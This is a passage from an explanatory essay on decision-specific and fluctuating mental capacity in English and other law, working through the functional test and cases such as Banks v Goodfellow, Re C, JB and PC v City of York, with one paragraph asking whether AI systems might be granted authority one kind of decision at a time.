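# Decision-specific and fluctuating capacity as a basis for partial autonomy

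## What does it mean to have capacity for one decision but not another?

In law, capacity is a person's ability to make a particular decision for themselves at the time they have to make it. Judges, doctors, banks and care homes use it to decide whether an adult's choice should stand or someone else should choose instead. Older laws often treated competence as a single ability that an adult either had or had lost. Many countries now assess capacity for a specific decision at a specific time, so the same person can have capacity for one decision but not another.

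Ruth, an imaginary woman of eighty-one, has dementia. She can explain why she wants to stay in her flat near her sister and not move to a care home, and she chooses her own meals. She also owns shares and bonds, but she can no longer follow what her broker tells her about them, however slowly he explains. She is sharp in the morning, but by nine at night she is often unsure which town she lives in. If her daughter raised the care home then, Ruth could not keep the question in mind.

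A single verdict on Ruth's capacity for all decisions would harm her either way. If the law treats her as competent, her savings are at risk. If it treats her as incompetent, she loses the right to make decisions about her flat and meals as well as her shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* counts both mistakes as moral failures, since the first fails to protect someone who cannot decide and the second takes away a capable person's power to direct her own life.

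Capacity concerns what Ruth is able to do, while legal capacity is her standing to hold rights and to exercise them with legal effect. She owns the shares either way, but it is in doubt whether her signature can sell them. A person can have capacity without legal capacity, as could happen under an old English rule. The Mental Health Act 1983 allowed the Court of Protection to take over the property of someone who could not manage it because of mental disorder. According to the Law Commission's *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision-Making* (1991), a consultation paper from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, that person then had no legal power to enter into any transaction with the property, even one he was able to handle. He might have had capacity to sell his car, for example, but he could not legally sell it. The only exception was that he could still make a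 will, if he was fit to make one.

If Ruth lacks capacity for the portfolio, someone else has to decide about it for her, and English law requires that person to act in her best interests. The meaning of "best interests" has changed. In *Re F*, a case about sterilising a woman who could not consent, the House of Lords judged best interests by the test for medical negligence, so a doctor acted lawfully if a responsible body of medical opinion would have accepted the decision. Critics objected that this gave patients only a right not to suffer negligent decisions. *Mental capacity* (2018), a review written for psychiatrists, explains that under the present statute the decision-maker must also try to find out what the person wants, and may infer this from behaviour and habits as well as words. Ruth's wishes about the portfolio therefore still matter when someone else decides.

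Many countries appoint a guardian to make decisions on a person's behalf. A plenary guardian has authority over all of the person's affairs, and a limited guardian has authority over listed matters only. A plenary guardian could choose Ruth's investments, her address and even her meals. A limited guardian with power over her investments would have no say in the rest. Ruth would then have partial autonomy, which means authority to decide some matters, or at some times, while somebody else keeps authority over the others. When the Law Commission published *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision-Making* (1993), its second consultation paper under that title, New Zealand's courts could already act for someone who lacked capacity "wholly or partly".

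### Status, outcome and function

The Law Commission took up the subject in 1989. The Law Society had been pressing for a review, and *Re F* had drawn public attention to the fact that nobody, not even a court, could make a medical decision for an adult who was unable to make it. *Mental Incapacity*, the Commission's own history of the project, repeats a description of the existing law as "complicated, inflexible and piecemeal". Before the Commission could say who should decide for people without capacity, it had to say how to identify them, and in the 1991 paper it compared three approaches.

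Under a status test, people lack the power to decide because of a fact about them, such as their age, their diagnosis or the ward they live on. The voting age is a familiar example and shows the method at its best. A clerk checks a date of birth instead of interviewing seventeen-year-olds about the candidates, and any other clerk would reach the same answer. Teenagers know years ahead when they will be able to vote. The test costs almost nothing to run, and officials cannot bend it to exclude people whose politics they dislike.

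At common law in England, a person with a mental incapacity could vote only during a lucid interval, and the presiding officer at the polling station apparently had to judge, at the moment of voting, whether the voter could tell the candidates apart. Parliament abolished the common-law bar in the *Electoral Administration Act 2006*. The change is hard to regret, because a test of each voter's understanding, run by local officials on a busy day, would lead to worse mistakes than an age limit, which shuts out some well-informed children and lets in some badly confused adults.

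Status tests work much less well for illness than for age. The jury rules that the Law Commission described in 1991 excluded anyone with a mental illness or mental handicap who lived in a hospital because of it or regularly saw a doctor about it, however able that person was. A severely handicapped person who lived at home without regular treatment was eligible. The rule therefore excluded people who could have served and admitted others who could not. The comparison with voting also leaves out a difference between age and diagnosis. Everyone passes through childhood, and a seventeen-year-old has to wait only a year to vote, but Ruth's dementia will not go away with time. When the Commission asked for views, the great majority of those who replied called the notion of "extended minority" for disabled adults, in effect a permanent childhood, outdated and offensive.

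An outcome test judges capacity by the choice a person makes. If Ruth put her savings into a nephew's llama farm, the investment itself would be the evidence that she could not decide. This test has some appeal because relatives and doctors fear harm, and harm sometimes reveals a problem that an interview misses. *Mental capacity* cites work by Tan and colleagues on a small group of patients with anorexia nervosa, many of whom passed a standard test of decision-making while the illness was putting them in serious danger.

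The result of this test depends on the assessor's own values. Doctors don't recommend treatments they think foolish, so a patient who refuses a recommended treatment has already begun to fail. A right to decide is worth little if it lasts only as long as the doctor agrees. The test can also pass patients who lack capacity, an error people notice less. The same review describes a woman with severe depression who agreed to electroconvulsive therapy, as her doctors recommended. She had heard that it might kill her, and she believed that she deserved to die. Judged by outcome, she had made the right decision. In 1982, an American presidential commission on medical ethics sensibly concluded that disagreement with a patient's choice should start an inquiry into capacity but not settle it.

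Under a functional test, the assessor looks at how the person decides. In the English version, the assessor checks whether the person can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a choice. Ruth can therefore have capacity to decide about the flat even if her daughter is sure that staying there is a mistake, while she lacks capacity to decide about the portfolio even if she happens to sign what a prudent investor would have signed.

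The functional approach draws the finest distinctions of the three but is also the slowest, because someone has to sit down with Ruth for each decision in doubt. In 1991 the Law Commission described good practice as explaining the matter again in simpler terms if the person did not follow, seeing her in familiar surroundings with a relative or regular nurse present, and repeating the assessment on another occasion before finding that she lacked capacity. The results are also less predictable than those of a test based on age. The Commission doubted that doctors were applying any universal pass mark in borderline cases, and in 1993 it conceded that the functional test "is not easy to define or to apply", especially in deciding how much incapacity is enough. An assessor may also let the outcome influence the finding, by telling himself that a patient whose choice he dislikes has not weighed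 the information properly. *Mental capacity* calls this weakness the "Achilles heel" of the English statute.

The Law Commission knew most of this but still chose the functional approach in its final report, *Mental incapacity* (1995). It wanted people to make the decisions they were able to make, and any intervention by others to be as limited as possible. A status test cannot serve those aims because it takes decisions away from people who could have made them, and the Commission also thought it unfair and stigmatising. The outcome approach, it wrote, "penalises individuality and demands conformity at the expense of personal autonomy". The functional approach was also familiar to lawyers, since English judges had long used tests of understanding for contracts, marriages and wills. The 1991 paper had drawn more than 120 responses, and a large majority backed the functional approach, although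 they complained that the existing tests were unclear and wanted any new one to cater for partial and fluctuating capacity. Parliament put the recommendations into law in the Mental Capacity Act 2005.

The choice depends on a judgement about which errors matter most. The Commission accepted more expense and less certainty so that fewer people would lose the right to make decisions they could have made. That is worthwhile for a decision about where to live, which comes up rarely and matters a great deal to one person, but it would not be worthwhile for deciding which of millions of people may vote. The functional approach has never replaced the voting age.

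Status still plays a part in the law of capacity. Under the 2005 Act, a person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain causes the inability to decide. The Law Commission had argued for a requirement of this kind in 1993, partly to protect people who manage their affairs badly out of eccentricity or lack of interest. Respondents to its first paper seemed more distressed by overly broad protective powers than by any stigma in the words "mental disorder". A diagnosis is not enough on its own, because the assessor must still find that the person cannot make the decision. The CRPD Committee, which oversees the UN disability-rights convention, thinks even this test goes too far. Its *General Comment No. 6 on Equality and Non-discrimination* calls on states to stop denying legal capacity on any of the three models, including the functional one.

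### Between matters and over time

According to the official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, whether a person lacks capacity depends on the particular time and the particular matter, "not on any theoretical ability to make decisions generally". The matter is the decision or group of decisions being assessed. The Australian Law Reform Commission's principles list the two points separately, stating that a person's ability depends on the kind of decision and that it may evolve or fluctuate over time.

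Capacity can vary by decision, over time, or both. A man with a stable brain injury may be able to run a household budget but unable at any time to manage a large compensation award. A woman with a serious infection may be too confused on Tuesday to decide anything, and by Friday may be able to decide everything again. Ruth's capacity varies in both ways. She can't manage the portfolio at any time of day, but she can decide about the care home at ten in the morning and not at nine at night. Capacity that comes and goes for the same decision, as hers does for the care home, is called fluctuating capacity.

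Some matters take more understanding than others, so authority can be divided by subject. English law had long required less understanding to marry than to make a complicated will, because marriage is a fairly simple idea. The division is easy to draw for Ruth, who keeps control of her home and meals while someone else manages her investments. A court can set this out in an order that her bank can read, and the order stays accurate as long as her abilities stay roughly the same. Limited guardianship is designed for cases like hers. It also fits what the Law Commission heard from the public, who showed very little support for labelling every incapacitated adult and assigning each one a permanent substitute decision-maker.

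When a person's capacity varies over time, what they can decide depends on the occasion, which is harder to put on paper. A list of matters can't capture this, because a decision about the care home is the same matter in the morning and at night. Often the answer is to wait and ask Ruth after breakfast. The law of wills has long allowed a person whose condition fluctuates to make a valid will in a lucid interval. In 1991 this was true even of someone whose property the Court of Protection had taken over.

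But waiting depends on someone noticing what state Ruth is in. A buyer or a care-home manager can check a court order to see which matters are hers to decide, but he can't learn from it whether she is clear-headed this afternoon. Some decisions also can't wait until morning, and others are ongoing. A person who manages her own investments has to be able to respond whenever the market or the broker requires it, and a few good hours a day may not be enough. Partial autonomy by time therefore requires continual monitoring, whereas a careful assessment and occasional review are enough for partial autonomy by subject.

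People now ask the same question about AI systems. The companies that make them have nearly complete authority over them and can restrict, alter or withdraw them at will. The systems' abilities are uneven, so performance on one task may be a poor guide to performance on another. The systems' position is enough like Ruth's to raise the question of whether they should be given authority over one kind of decision at a time, if at all.

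## How does a functional test of capacity work?

Ruth's daughter wants her to move into the care home, and Ruth refuses. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires everyone involved to assume that Ruth can make this decision herself. If the family goes to the Court of Protection, which hears capacity cases, her daughter will have to prove that Ruth probably can't.

The assumption of capacity protects Ruth from people who would judge her incapable because of her diagnosis. But Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and Allen (2025), in *Mental Capacity Act / DoLS Codes of Practice Update*, quote a judge's warning that nobody may use it to avoid assessing a person whose capacity is in legitimate doubt. A social worker who finds Ruth's fridge empty and the gas on can't cite the assumption as a reason not to assess her.

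The daughter must also show that people have tried to help Ruth decide. The Act requires "all practicable steps", which for Ruth might mean visiting her in the morning, showing her photographs of the room on offer and having her sister sit with her. In the UK Supreme Court's *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), Lord Stephens explained that a challenge to someone's capacity fails if the challenger cannot show that anyone took such steps. Some support does not count as help. In a 2025 case that Ruck Keene and colleagues cite, Mr Justice Cobb considered a person who could decide well only under continuous and more or less compulsory supervision. He thought decisions made in those conditions lacked the self-determination that capacity is supposed to involve.

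The daughter also cannot win by arguing that staying in the flat is foolish, because under the Act nobody may treat a person as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision". *Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust v JB*, a case note from the London barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers, concerns a woman with a psychiatric disorder who had refused surgery that might save her life. Her doctors were unanimous and their advice was uncontroversial. The court still held that flaws in her reasoning did not amount to incapacity just because she had the disorder.

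### Matter, information, ability, cause

A court now begins by stating the matter the person has to decide. For Ruth, it might be whether to stay in her flat or move to the care home. People disagree about how broadly to define a matter, but the court has to settle the wording first because the rest of the test depends on it.

Next the court lists the relevant information, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or not deciding. Ruth would need to know roughly what each place is like, who would help her at night, what the home costs, how often she would see her sister, and what might happen if she fell while alone in the flat. The court must keep the list short. Lord Stephens warned against expecting people with impairments to foresee more consequences, or to analyse them in more detail, than other adults do. Ruth therefore doesn't have to work out her annual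 risk of a broken hip, since few people do that when choosing a home.

The court then asks whether Ruth can do four things with the information. She must be able to do all four to make the decision. First, she must be able to understand the information, if necessary with the help of simple language or pictures. Second, she must be able to retain it, but only for long enough to decide (*Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*, 2005). If she has forgotten the conversation by supper, she may still have had capacity during it. Third, she must be able to use or weigh the information to reach her choice. Fourth, she must be able to communicate that choice by any means, even blinking.

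Parliament expected the last requirement to matter for very few people, such as some people with locked-in syndrome, who may understand everything but be unable to communicate. Ruck Keene and colleagues report that judges have since extended it to people who cannot express a stable preference, reasoning that the assessor then cannot tell what the person really wants.

If Ruth fails the functional test, the remaining question is whether an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain is the cause. The leading case is *PC v City of York*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2013. 39 Essex Chambers' *PC & NC v City of York Council* (2013) sets out the facts. PC, a woman with a learning disability, married NC in 2006 while he was serving thirteen years in prison for serious sexual offences. She believed that he was innocent and that his previous wives had framed him. As his release approached,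 the local authority went to court to stop her living with him.

The trial judge found that PC had had capacity to marry and could make every other decision then in dispute, but could not understand or weigh the danger her husband posed. He said that this inability "significantly relates" to her disability. The Court of Appeal overturned his decision. Lord Justice McFarlane thought the judge's phrase described a weaker link than the statute's "because of". The judge had also failed to explain how a disability that left PC able to run the rest of her life, apart from conducting litigation, could prevent her from making this one decision. Many women with no disability live with dangerous men against all advice, and the Court of Protection has no power to rescue them. Lord Justice Lewison concluded that the court must leave PC to decide and "hope that everything turns out well in the end".

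Refusing to believe the worst of a husband is common, so the court was right to ask for evidence that PC's refusal came from her disability. But a learning disability and ordinary wishful thinking can work together in the same person, and the trial judge had noticed both in PC. It is hard to imagine a psychologist separating them cleanly. The result is uncomfortable because a strict causal test will sometimes leave a person unprotected when nobody can separate the two causes.

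The Act's official Code of Practice, which dates from 2007, puts these questions in the opposite order, telling assessors to look for an impairment first and an inability second. The danger is that an assessor who starts from a diagnosis of dementia may too easily blame it for any inability they then find. In *JB* the UK Supreme Court said that inability comes first. Griffith (2025), in *Determining mental capacity*, an article for nurses, argues that the judges did not reverse the Code's order and only wanted to restore the emphasis on cause. That reading is difficult to maintain, since the Court of Appeal said in *MacPherson v Sunderland City Council* (2024) that the Code was in "direct contradiction" to *JB* and that all assessments should follow the Supreme Court. Griffith's own summary for nurses also puts inability first. Even so, when Ruck Keene and colleagues wrote in November 2025,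 the government had never updated the Code, so professionals had a legal duty to have regard to a document that was wrong about the order of the test.

### A will and a foot

Judges had worked out much of this before Parliament legislated. John Banks, who lived in the north of England in the 1860s, had spent time in the county asylum. He believed that a dead man named Featherstone Alexander pursued and molested him, and he became violently excited when anyone mentioned the name. He also thought he could see devils. From September 1863 he had epileptic fits, and his doctor thought him insane and incapable of business throughout.

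In December of that year Banks made a will leaving his property to his niece Margaret Goodfellow, who lived with him. At the same meeting he dealt with his agent, Tolson, who collected about £80 a year in rent from his cottages. To spare himself the risk and trouble, Banks had suggested that Tolson lease the cottages. He now added up the rents and offered Tolson a seven-year lease at £76 a year. When Tolson tried to pay part of what he owed by cheque, Banks pointed out that there was no bank nearby and told him to pay the money into one at Keswick.

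After Banks and his niece had both died, another relative challenged the will. Earlier judges had said that the mind is "one and indivisible", so a delusion about anything made the whole mind unsound and the will void. In *Banks v Goodfellow* (1870), Sir Alexander Cockburn of the Queen's Bench declined to speculate about the nature of the mind, but observed that its faculties can fail separately, much as one part of the body can be diseased while the rest is healthy. A person making a will had to understand what a will does, know roughly what property he had, and be able to appreciate the claims of the people he ought to consider. A disorder must not have distorted his affections, and a delusion must not have influenced his gifts. Banks met that test because the dead man in his delusion had no connection with the niece or the cottages.

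A finding that Banks was generally insane would have been accurate enough, but it would have given the wrong answer about his will. Under the judgment, delusions could still invalidate a will. Cockburn thought that if Banks had believed people were persecuting him and had cut a child out of his will, it would be reasonable to infer that the delusion was responsible, even if Banks had never named the child as an enemy.

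*Banks v Goodfellow* sets a test of capacity that applies only to making a will, and courts still use it. According to Legal Futures' *Electronic wills at heart of overhaul of 188-year-old law*, judges apply it when someone disputes a will after a death, but the Court of Protection applies the 2005 Act when deciding whether a living person can make one. The Law Commission wants the Act's test to govern both, but its *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) left the decision to the government.

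The test for medical treatment came from the case of C, a patient whose delusions were more closely related to the decision. He was sixty-eight, had paranoid schizophrenia, and had spent about thirty years in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. According to *Capacity* (Wheeler, 2023), he imagined that he had enjoyed an international career in medicine and had never lost a patient. In September 1993 he developed gangrene in his foot. A surgeon put his chance of survival without amputation below the knee at no more than 15 per cent, and C said that he would rather die with two feet than live with one.

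*The Right to Choose* (1994), a comment in a Singapore law journal, describes what happened next. The surgeon booked the amputation anyway, hoping that C would change his mind, and Broadmoor apparently believed briefly that the amputation could go ahead if two surgeons agreed that C was incapable. A solicitor intervened. The surgeon made clear that he would not operate without C's consent, and C agreed to a smaller operation to remove the dead tissue, which worked. But the hospital would not promise not to amputate in future, so C asked the High Court for an order.

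C's own psychiatrist firmly believed that he could not decide. Mr Justice Thorpe rejected her evidence, partly because nobody had told her that the smaller operation had reduced the danger. He thought her belief that C would soon die had influenced her assessment of his mind. An outside expert thought C's illness had reduced but not destroyed his ability to decide. For instance, C did not suspect his doctors of causing the gangrene, as a man with persecutory delusions easily might have. The amputation was also dangerous, with a 15 per cent risk of death.

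*Patient can refuse treatment* (1993), a law report in The Independent, records the judge's three-stage test, in which the patient has to take in and retain the information, believe it, and weigh it to arrive at a choice. The judge said that C's general capacity was impaired, but that nobody had shown that he didn't understand this treatment well enough. The order forbade the hospital to amputate his leg without his written consent. Wheeler says there is reason to believe that C lived for at least another ten years and died of heart disease. His survival doesn't prove he had capacity in 1993, because people without capacity can make lucky guesses. A better argument for the ruling is that the evidence of incapacity was mostly about C's illness and very little about his reasons for keeping his leg.

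### How a change of wording decided a case

*A Local Authority v JB* shows how much the first step can affect the outcome. JB was thirty-eight, with autism and brain damage from severe epilepsy. He lived in supported housing under a plan that limited his internet use and required staff to accompany him whenever he went out. He told a psychologist that his "number one priority" was to get a woman as a sexual partner. He had a history of touching women who did not want it, and of seeking out women who were especially vulnerable. The psychologist thought he was at high risk of committing a sexual assault if he went out unsupported.

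JB understood the mechanics of sex, as well as pregnancy, infections and contraception, and he knew that he could say yes or no himself. He did not understand the other person's side of consent. He thought that a woman who had agreed could not change her mind halfway through, and he was visibly shaken when the psychologist suggested otherwise. He expected a partner who objected to give him obvious signs, but he also said that he couldn't read women's signs.

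When the case first came to court, in 2019, both sides described the matter as whether JB could *consent to* sexual relations. The judge found that he could, because consenting means agreeing to something another person proposes, and JB understood everything he needed to know to accept or refuse. In 2020 the Court of Appeal asked instead whether he could decide to *engage in* sexual relations, which was closer to his situation because he wanted to initiate them. The new wording made the other person's consent relevant information, since someone who starts a sexual encounter has to know that it may happen only if, and only for as long as, the other person agrees. JB could no longer pass the test, although he had not changed between the two hearings.

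JB's lawyers argued on appeal that the Act exists to protect the person it assesses, and that protecting the public is the job of the criminal law. The UK Supreme Court replied that foreseeable consequences include consequences for other people. The consequences for JB were serious enough in any case, because he risked prison, which the psychologist expected to significantly harm his mental health.

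JB's lawyers also objected that consent is too complicated an idea to demand of people with impairments. Guidance for criminal judges lists eight ways of proving that it was absent. Lord Stephens answered that JB did not need to know any of them, but did need to understand that the other person must be able to consent and must in fact consent throughout. To keep the requirement simple, the court replaced "must have the capacity to consent" in the Court of Appeal's list with "must be able to". The lawyers also argued that people make decisions about sex by instinct, and that the court was imposing a cerebral exercise on disabled people alone. The court rejected this because everybody who has sex has to think about whether the other person is willing, whether or not that counts as analysis.

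According to the website Mental Capacity Law and Policy, the central question is whether everyone should be able to understand this. If so, requiring it of JB is not discriminatory. The court was surely right that everyone should. But the law treats people who fail to understand it differently depending on the cause. A man with no impairment who shares JB's opinion about changing one's mind is free to go dancing unsupervised until he commits an offence. The Act applies to JB before any offence because his misunderstanding comes from autism. The relevant information is the same for both men, and they are treated differently only because the last step of the test concerns the cause of the misunderstanding.

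A finding of incapacity is unusually harsh when the decision is about sex. Someone else can choose Ruth's investments for her, but the Act forbids anyone to consent to sex on another person's behalf, so a person who lacks capacity for it has to go without. Perhaps for that reason, the court was careful about how it ended the case. It said that, on the available information, JB was unable to make the decision because of his autism. But it made no final declaration and sent the case back to the original judge, because the first hearing had not explored the point properly. The duty to give practical help continued in the meantime. The local authority had engaged a psychologist to work with JB on consent and his attitudes to women, and he had attended every session.

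### Knowing the facts and believing them

American assessors commonly use four abilities that the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso derived from American law in the 1980s. Two of them, expressing a choice and understanding, have obvious English counterparts. Reasoning means being able to compare the options and reach a choice logically from the facts, and it partly overlaps with weighing. Appreciation means recognising that the facts apply to oneself, and the English list does not include it separately.

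Other statutes set different tests. Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015 tests almost the same four abilities as the English Act but does not require an impairment to have caused the problem. This removes the last trace of a status test, along with the protection for eccentrics that the Law Commission had wanted. In California, sections 810 to 813 of the Probate Code presume capacity and do not allow a finding of incapacity based on a diagnosis alone. A court needs evidence of a deficit in a particular mental function, such as attention, memory or the control of mood, and of a link between that deficit and the decision. The person must be able to "understand and appreciate" the likely consequences, including those for other people where appropriate. For medical treatment, the patient must also be able to take part in the decision by a rational thought process.

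A person can understand a fact without appreciating it. The Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *Unwanted amputation and its likely aftermath* (2020), written by volunteers who observe hearings, describes a Mr Smith, who had schizophrenia and a blackened, painful foot. He believed that a former neighbour was causing the trouble with a gadget that controlled his body. Even if Mr Smith could repeat everything the surgeon had told him about gangrene, and agreed that it kills people who leave it untreated, he would see no reason to have an operation, because he didn't believe he had it. On the American list, he would meet the test of understanding but not that of appreciation. In California, his delusion would count as a deficit directly linked to the decision.

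An English court has to classify Mr Smith's delusion under one of the Act's criteria. Belief was a separate stage of the test in C's case, but Parliament left it out of the Act, and Wheeler describes the "use" of information as its replacement. In *Local Authority X v MM* (2007), Mr Justice Munby held that the omission made no difference, because a person who does not believe information does not truly understand it and cannot use or weigh it. The observers' account likewise treats Mr Smith's delusion as a failure to understand. For a patient like him, the English and American tests should give the same result, although the criteria have different names.

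They are more likely to differ over someone like C. The outside expert said that C took in the information without really believing it, and could not tell whether illness, ordinary conviction or both were responsible. The judge found that C believed it "in his own way", which was generous, because C accepted that he would die but not that his foot would be the cause. An assessor who treated appreciation as a separate requirement might well have failed him. Appelbaum and Grisso partly guard against this by counting disbelief against a patient only if it is seriously unrealistic and comes from the illness. Faith in God or distrust of surgeons would not be enough. This caution is sensible because an assessor usually has to compare the patient's beliefs with the doctors' forecast, which in C's case was already out of date when his psychiatrist relied on it.

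The two tests can also differ in the other direction, when a patient believes everything she is told. A woman with anorexia may accept that she is starving and that it could kill her, and may argue about it lucidly, while her dread of gaining weight prevents any of this from affecting what she does. She has appreciation and, apparently, reasoning. Many of Tan's patients passed an interview that Grisso and Appelbaum had built around their four abilities. Under the English Act, an assessor can also ask whether a person's disorder stops her using the facts she understands to decide. An assessor who relies on this provision needs evidence that she is unable to give the danger any weight, since a person with capacity may know about the danger and decide that something else matters more.

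## How finely can a person's decisions be divided?

In JB's case, rewording the question reversed the answer. The same can happen with almost any decision, because a broad question involves more relevant information than a narrow one. Suppose a court asks whether Ruth can decide about "contact with other people". She would have to judge relatives, carers, salesmen and strangers at the door, and she could fail only because she can't judge salesmen. If the court asks only whether she can decide to see her sister, she needs to know little more than who her sister is and what their afternoons together are like. The narrow question leaves her more freedom, but it can also separate choices that depend on each other.

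For common decisions, judges can use lists they have already approved of what a person should understand. 39 Essex Chambers' *Relevant Information for Different Categories of Decisions* (2024) collects these lists. To decide about care, a person should understand what help they need, who would give it and what would happen without it. They should also know that carers sometimes treat people badly, and how to complain. They needn't know how the care is funded. To decide about contact with someone, they should understand who that person is, where and for how long they could meet, the benefits and drawbacks of seeing them, and any danger that person poses, but they don't need a general idea of what friendship is.

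The list for residence includes the area, the other people in the home, the bills, the chances to see family and, in broad terms, the care on offer there. For internet use, Mr Justice Cobb's 2019 list includes knowing that strangers may see a picture posted online and that people online may lie about who they are. 39 Essex Chambers tell assessors to fit each list to the person's real situation, and not to treat care and residence as separate questions when the person's needs connect them.

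### A choice of one home

The lists for residence, care and contact come largely from a 2013 judgment by Mrs Justice Theis. In *Bristol City Council v CC & Ors*, Theis (2026) had to apply them to CC, a 23-year-old man with a learning disability, psychosis and a long record of violence. He lived with his grandmother, with support from two carers for six hours each weekday, and wanted more independence.

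The psychologist in the case first reported that CC could not make decisions about contact with others. At the hearing he limited this to strangers, since gangs had exploited CC in the past. Theis then ruled that CC could decide about seeing his grandmother, mother, sister, cousin and the professionals he already dealt with, but not about seeing anyone else. A carer can easily follow this list, but its weakness is that the psychologist was less sure CC would notice if someone he knew became a danger to him, and that person would still be on it.

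The decision about where to live was harder to divide. The psychologist thought that CC could choose between homes if somebody else had already settled the care he would get in each. The Official Solicitor, who represented CC, supported a finding along those lines. The barrister for the local NHS bodies replied that anyone who can decide to do something must also be able to decide not to do it, and that CC could not understand what would happen if he lived somewhere without the right support. The council added that if CC left for such a place, the police would bring him back, so the finding would suggest he had a choice when he did not.

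Theis quoted an earlier case in which Mr Justice Poole had refused to separate care from residence. He pointed out that a choice between house A and house B is also a choice about the neighbours, the risks nearby and how well staff can keep watch, so care is "not simply a 'given'". Theis agreed that the separation could be artificial for CC, who did not understand why he needed care. But his grandmother's home was the only one on offer, and the psychologist accepted that CC understood what living there involved. Theis held that nobody had disproved his capacity to decide whether to live there. If another home became available, someone would have to assess him again.

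It is hard to see how CC passed, since the judge had just said that the relevant information must include the reasons for his care. The finding also gives him very little freedom, because he may decide to stay where he already lives, but the police will return him if he leaves.

### Marriage without sex

Two High Court judges disagree about whether a person can have capacity to marry without having capacity for sexual relations. In *NB v MI* (Mostyn, 2021), a woman who had suffered a catastrophic brain injury in a car accident when she was six wanted the court to find that she had been unable to consent to her marriage. She had married in Pakistan in 2013, and the marriage had failed. Mr Justice Mostyn thought she had been able to consent to it.

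Another judge had said in 2016 that nobody could marry without the capacity to make decisions about sex. Mostyn accepted that the two capacities would normally go together, but rejected this as an absolute rule because capacity is always specific to the issue. English law has long accepted marriages between people who live as brother and sister, and some people marry late in life for company. A future spouse needs to understand, in broad terms, only that marriage makes the couple a recognised union and that they can expect each other's "society, comfort and assistance".

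The other case concerns AC, a twenty-year-old woman with a moderate learning disability. In October 2024 she met a man at a family gathering in Pakistan and married him sixteen days later in an Islamic ceremony. The authorities stopped the family at the airport when they came home, and prosecutors charged AC's mother, her grandmother and a family friend with forcing her to marry. If the bride lacks capacity, this crime does not require threats or violence, so the prosecution depends on what capacity to marry means.

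Hayden (2026), in *A Local Authority v AC & Ors (Consent to Marriage)*, agreed with much of the earlier judgment. He wanted a simple test because many people marry without thinking about the legal duties of marriage, and because a complicated test could be especially hard on women for whom marriage is the only way to have children. AC would need to understand that two people were agreeing to join their lives, that they wanted others to recognise this, and that there is a formal process for entering and leaving a marriage. But he also held that both spouses must have capacity for sexual relations, whether or not they plan to have any.

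His reasons were partly historical, since sex and marriage have been linked for thousands of years, and partly protective, since a person who understood marriage but not sexual consent would be exposed to abuse by a spouse. He had warned in 2019, in *London Borough of Tower Hamlets v NB (Consent to Sex)*, against judging capacity in "artificial or conceptual silos". He did not accept that the sexless marriages showed that somebody who is unable to choose about sex can marry, because a celibate couple have made a choice and a man whose injuries prevent sex has no choice to make.

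Hayden is right about the celibate couple, because deciding to go without sex takes the same understanding as deciding to have it. His answer about the injured man is weaker, because Mostyn's example was a man who lacked the mental as well as the physical capacity to choose to have sex. Such a man might know exactly what marriage means and want a wife's company, yet Hayden's rule would prevent him from marrying. The better argument for the rule is that it protects people, since social workers can hardly supervise sex within a marriage. But the rule also stops people from marrying partners who are no danger to them.

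A court could avoid that by considering who the partner is, but judges have long assessed capacity to marry in general. In 2004 Mr Justice Munby explained that the marriage contract is the same whether the groom is "a loving pauper" or "a wife-beating millionaire". According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Stockport MBC v EKK* (2025), a local authority argued after the Supreme Court's decision about JB that assessing capacity to marry in the abstract was wrong.

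Few couples will be affected. Hayden thought it "vanishingly unlikely" that someone would have capacity for marriage but not for sex, and the point made no difference in the 2021 case. The experts there disagreed about whether the woman had been able to marry, but Mostyn sided with a neuropsychologist who had found her capable of both. The point could still matter a great deal to a family in court. Irwin Mitchell's *A Local Authority v AC (Consent to Marriage) [2026]* (2026), published by the law firm that acted for AC, describes the decision as a new legal test. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) describes two judgments "pointing in diametrically opposite directions" and calls for an appeal court to settle the question and also decide whether the partner's identity should count.

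### Does agreeing to be assessed need its own assessment?

A psychologist working for the police had concluded that AC could not consent to marriage, and her family's lawyers wanted a different expert to assess her. If agreeing to be assessed is a decision, AC might lack capacity for that too, and somebody would have to assess whether she did. She might then lack capacity to agree to that assessment, and so on without end.

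Hayden held that, on these facts, taking part in the assessment was a decision about AC's welfare. If she could not make that decision, the Court of Protection would have to decide whether the assessment was in her best interests. He approved a list of ten plain statements she would need to understand, including that the expert must tell the judge the truth and not pick a side, that her family could choose whether to use the report, and that her refusal might affect whether the trial went ahead. This test is much harder to meet than his test for getting married.

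39 Essex Chambers think courts should confine this ruling to its unusual facts, in which defendants wanted the assessment for their own case. They write that applying it as a general rule would mean "staring down an infinity well". They argue that the assessor decides whether to assess, and needs to know on what basis he may act. The person being assessed doesn't make that decision, so nobody has to make it for her. Making it for her wouldn't help either, because she will either talk to the assessor or not.

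Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity to consent to having capacity assessed* describes a doctor who can save a patient's life with a procedure but doubts that the patient has the capacity to decide about it. Suppose the doctor first tests whether the patient can consent to a capacity assessment, and finds that the patient can but refuses. The doctor then has too much doubt to assume that the patient can decide about the procedure, but no permission to assess whether he can. The website makes an exception for people who ask for an assessment themselves, for example to protect an advance refusal of treatment from later challenge.

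Some experts want assessors to seek the person's consent to an assessment. O'Keeffe and Donnelly (2024) argue in *Informed consent for capacity assessment* that an assessment is itself risky because the person may lose the right to decide. Someone who has refused an operation has an obvious reason to refuse an assessment that could overturn the refusal. Ireland's official code already requires informed consent. In England, Hayden said in a 2017 case that failing to explain an assessment's purpose to a teenager was "probably fatal to any conclusion" drawn from it.

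The regress begins only if every consent needs a formal test, which O'Keeffe and Donnelly do not require. If a person seems unable to consent, they would let the assessor continue as long as the person doesn't object and stands to benefit. If a person refuses, the assessor may sometimes reach a conclusion from other evidence, which also gives the doctor a way to proceed. Explaining the assessment and asking permission takes a few minutes and is worth doing, but it will rarely be worth running a second assessment to find out whether the person was able to give permission.

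### Ten purchases

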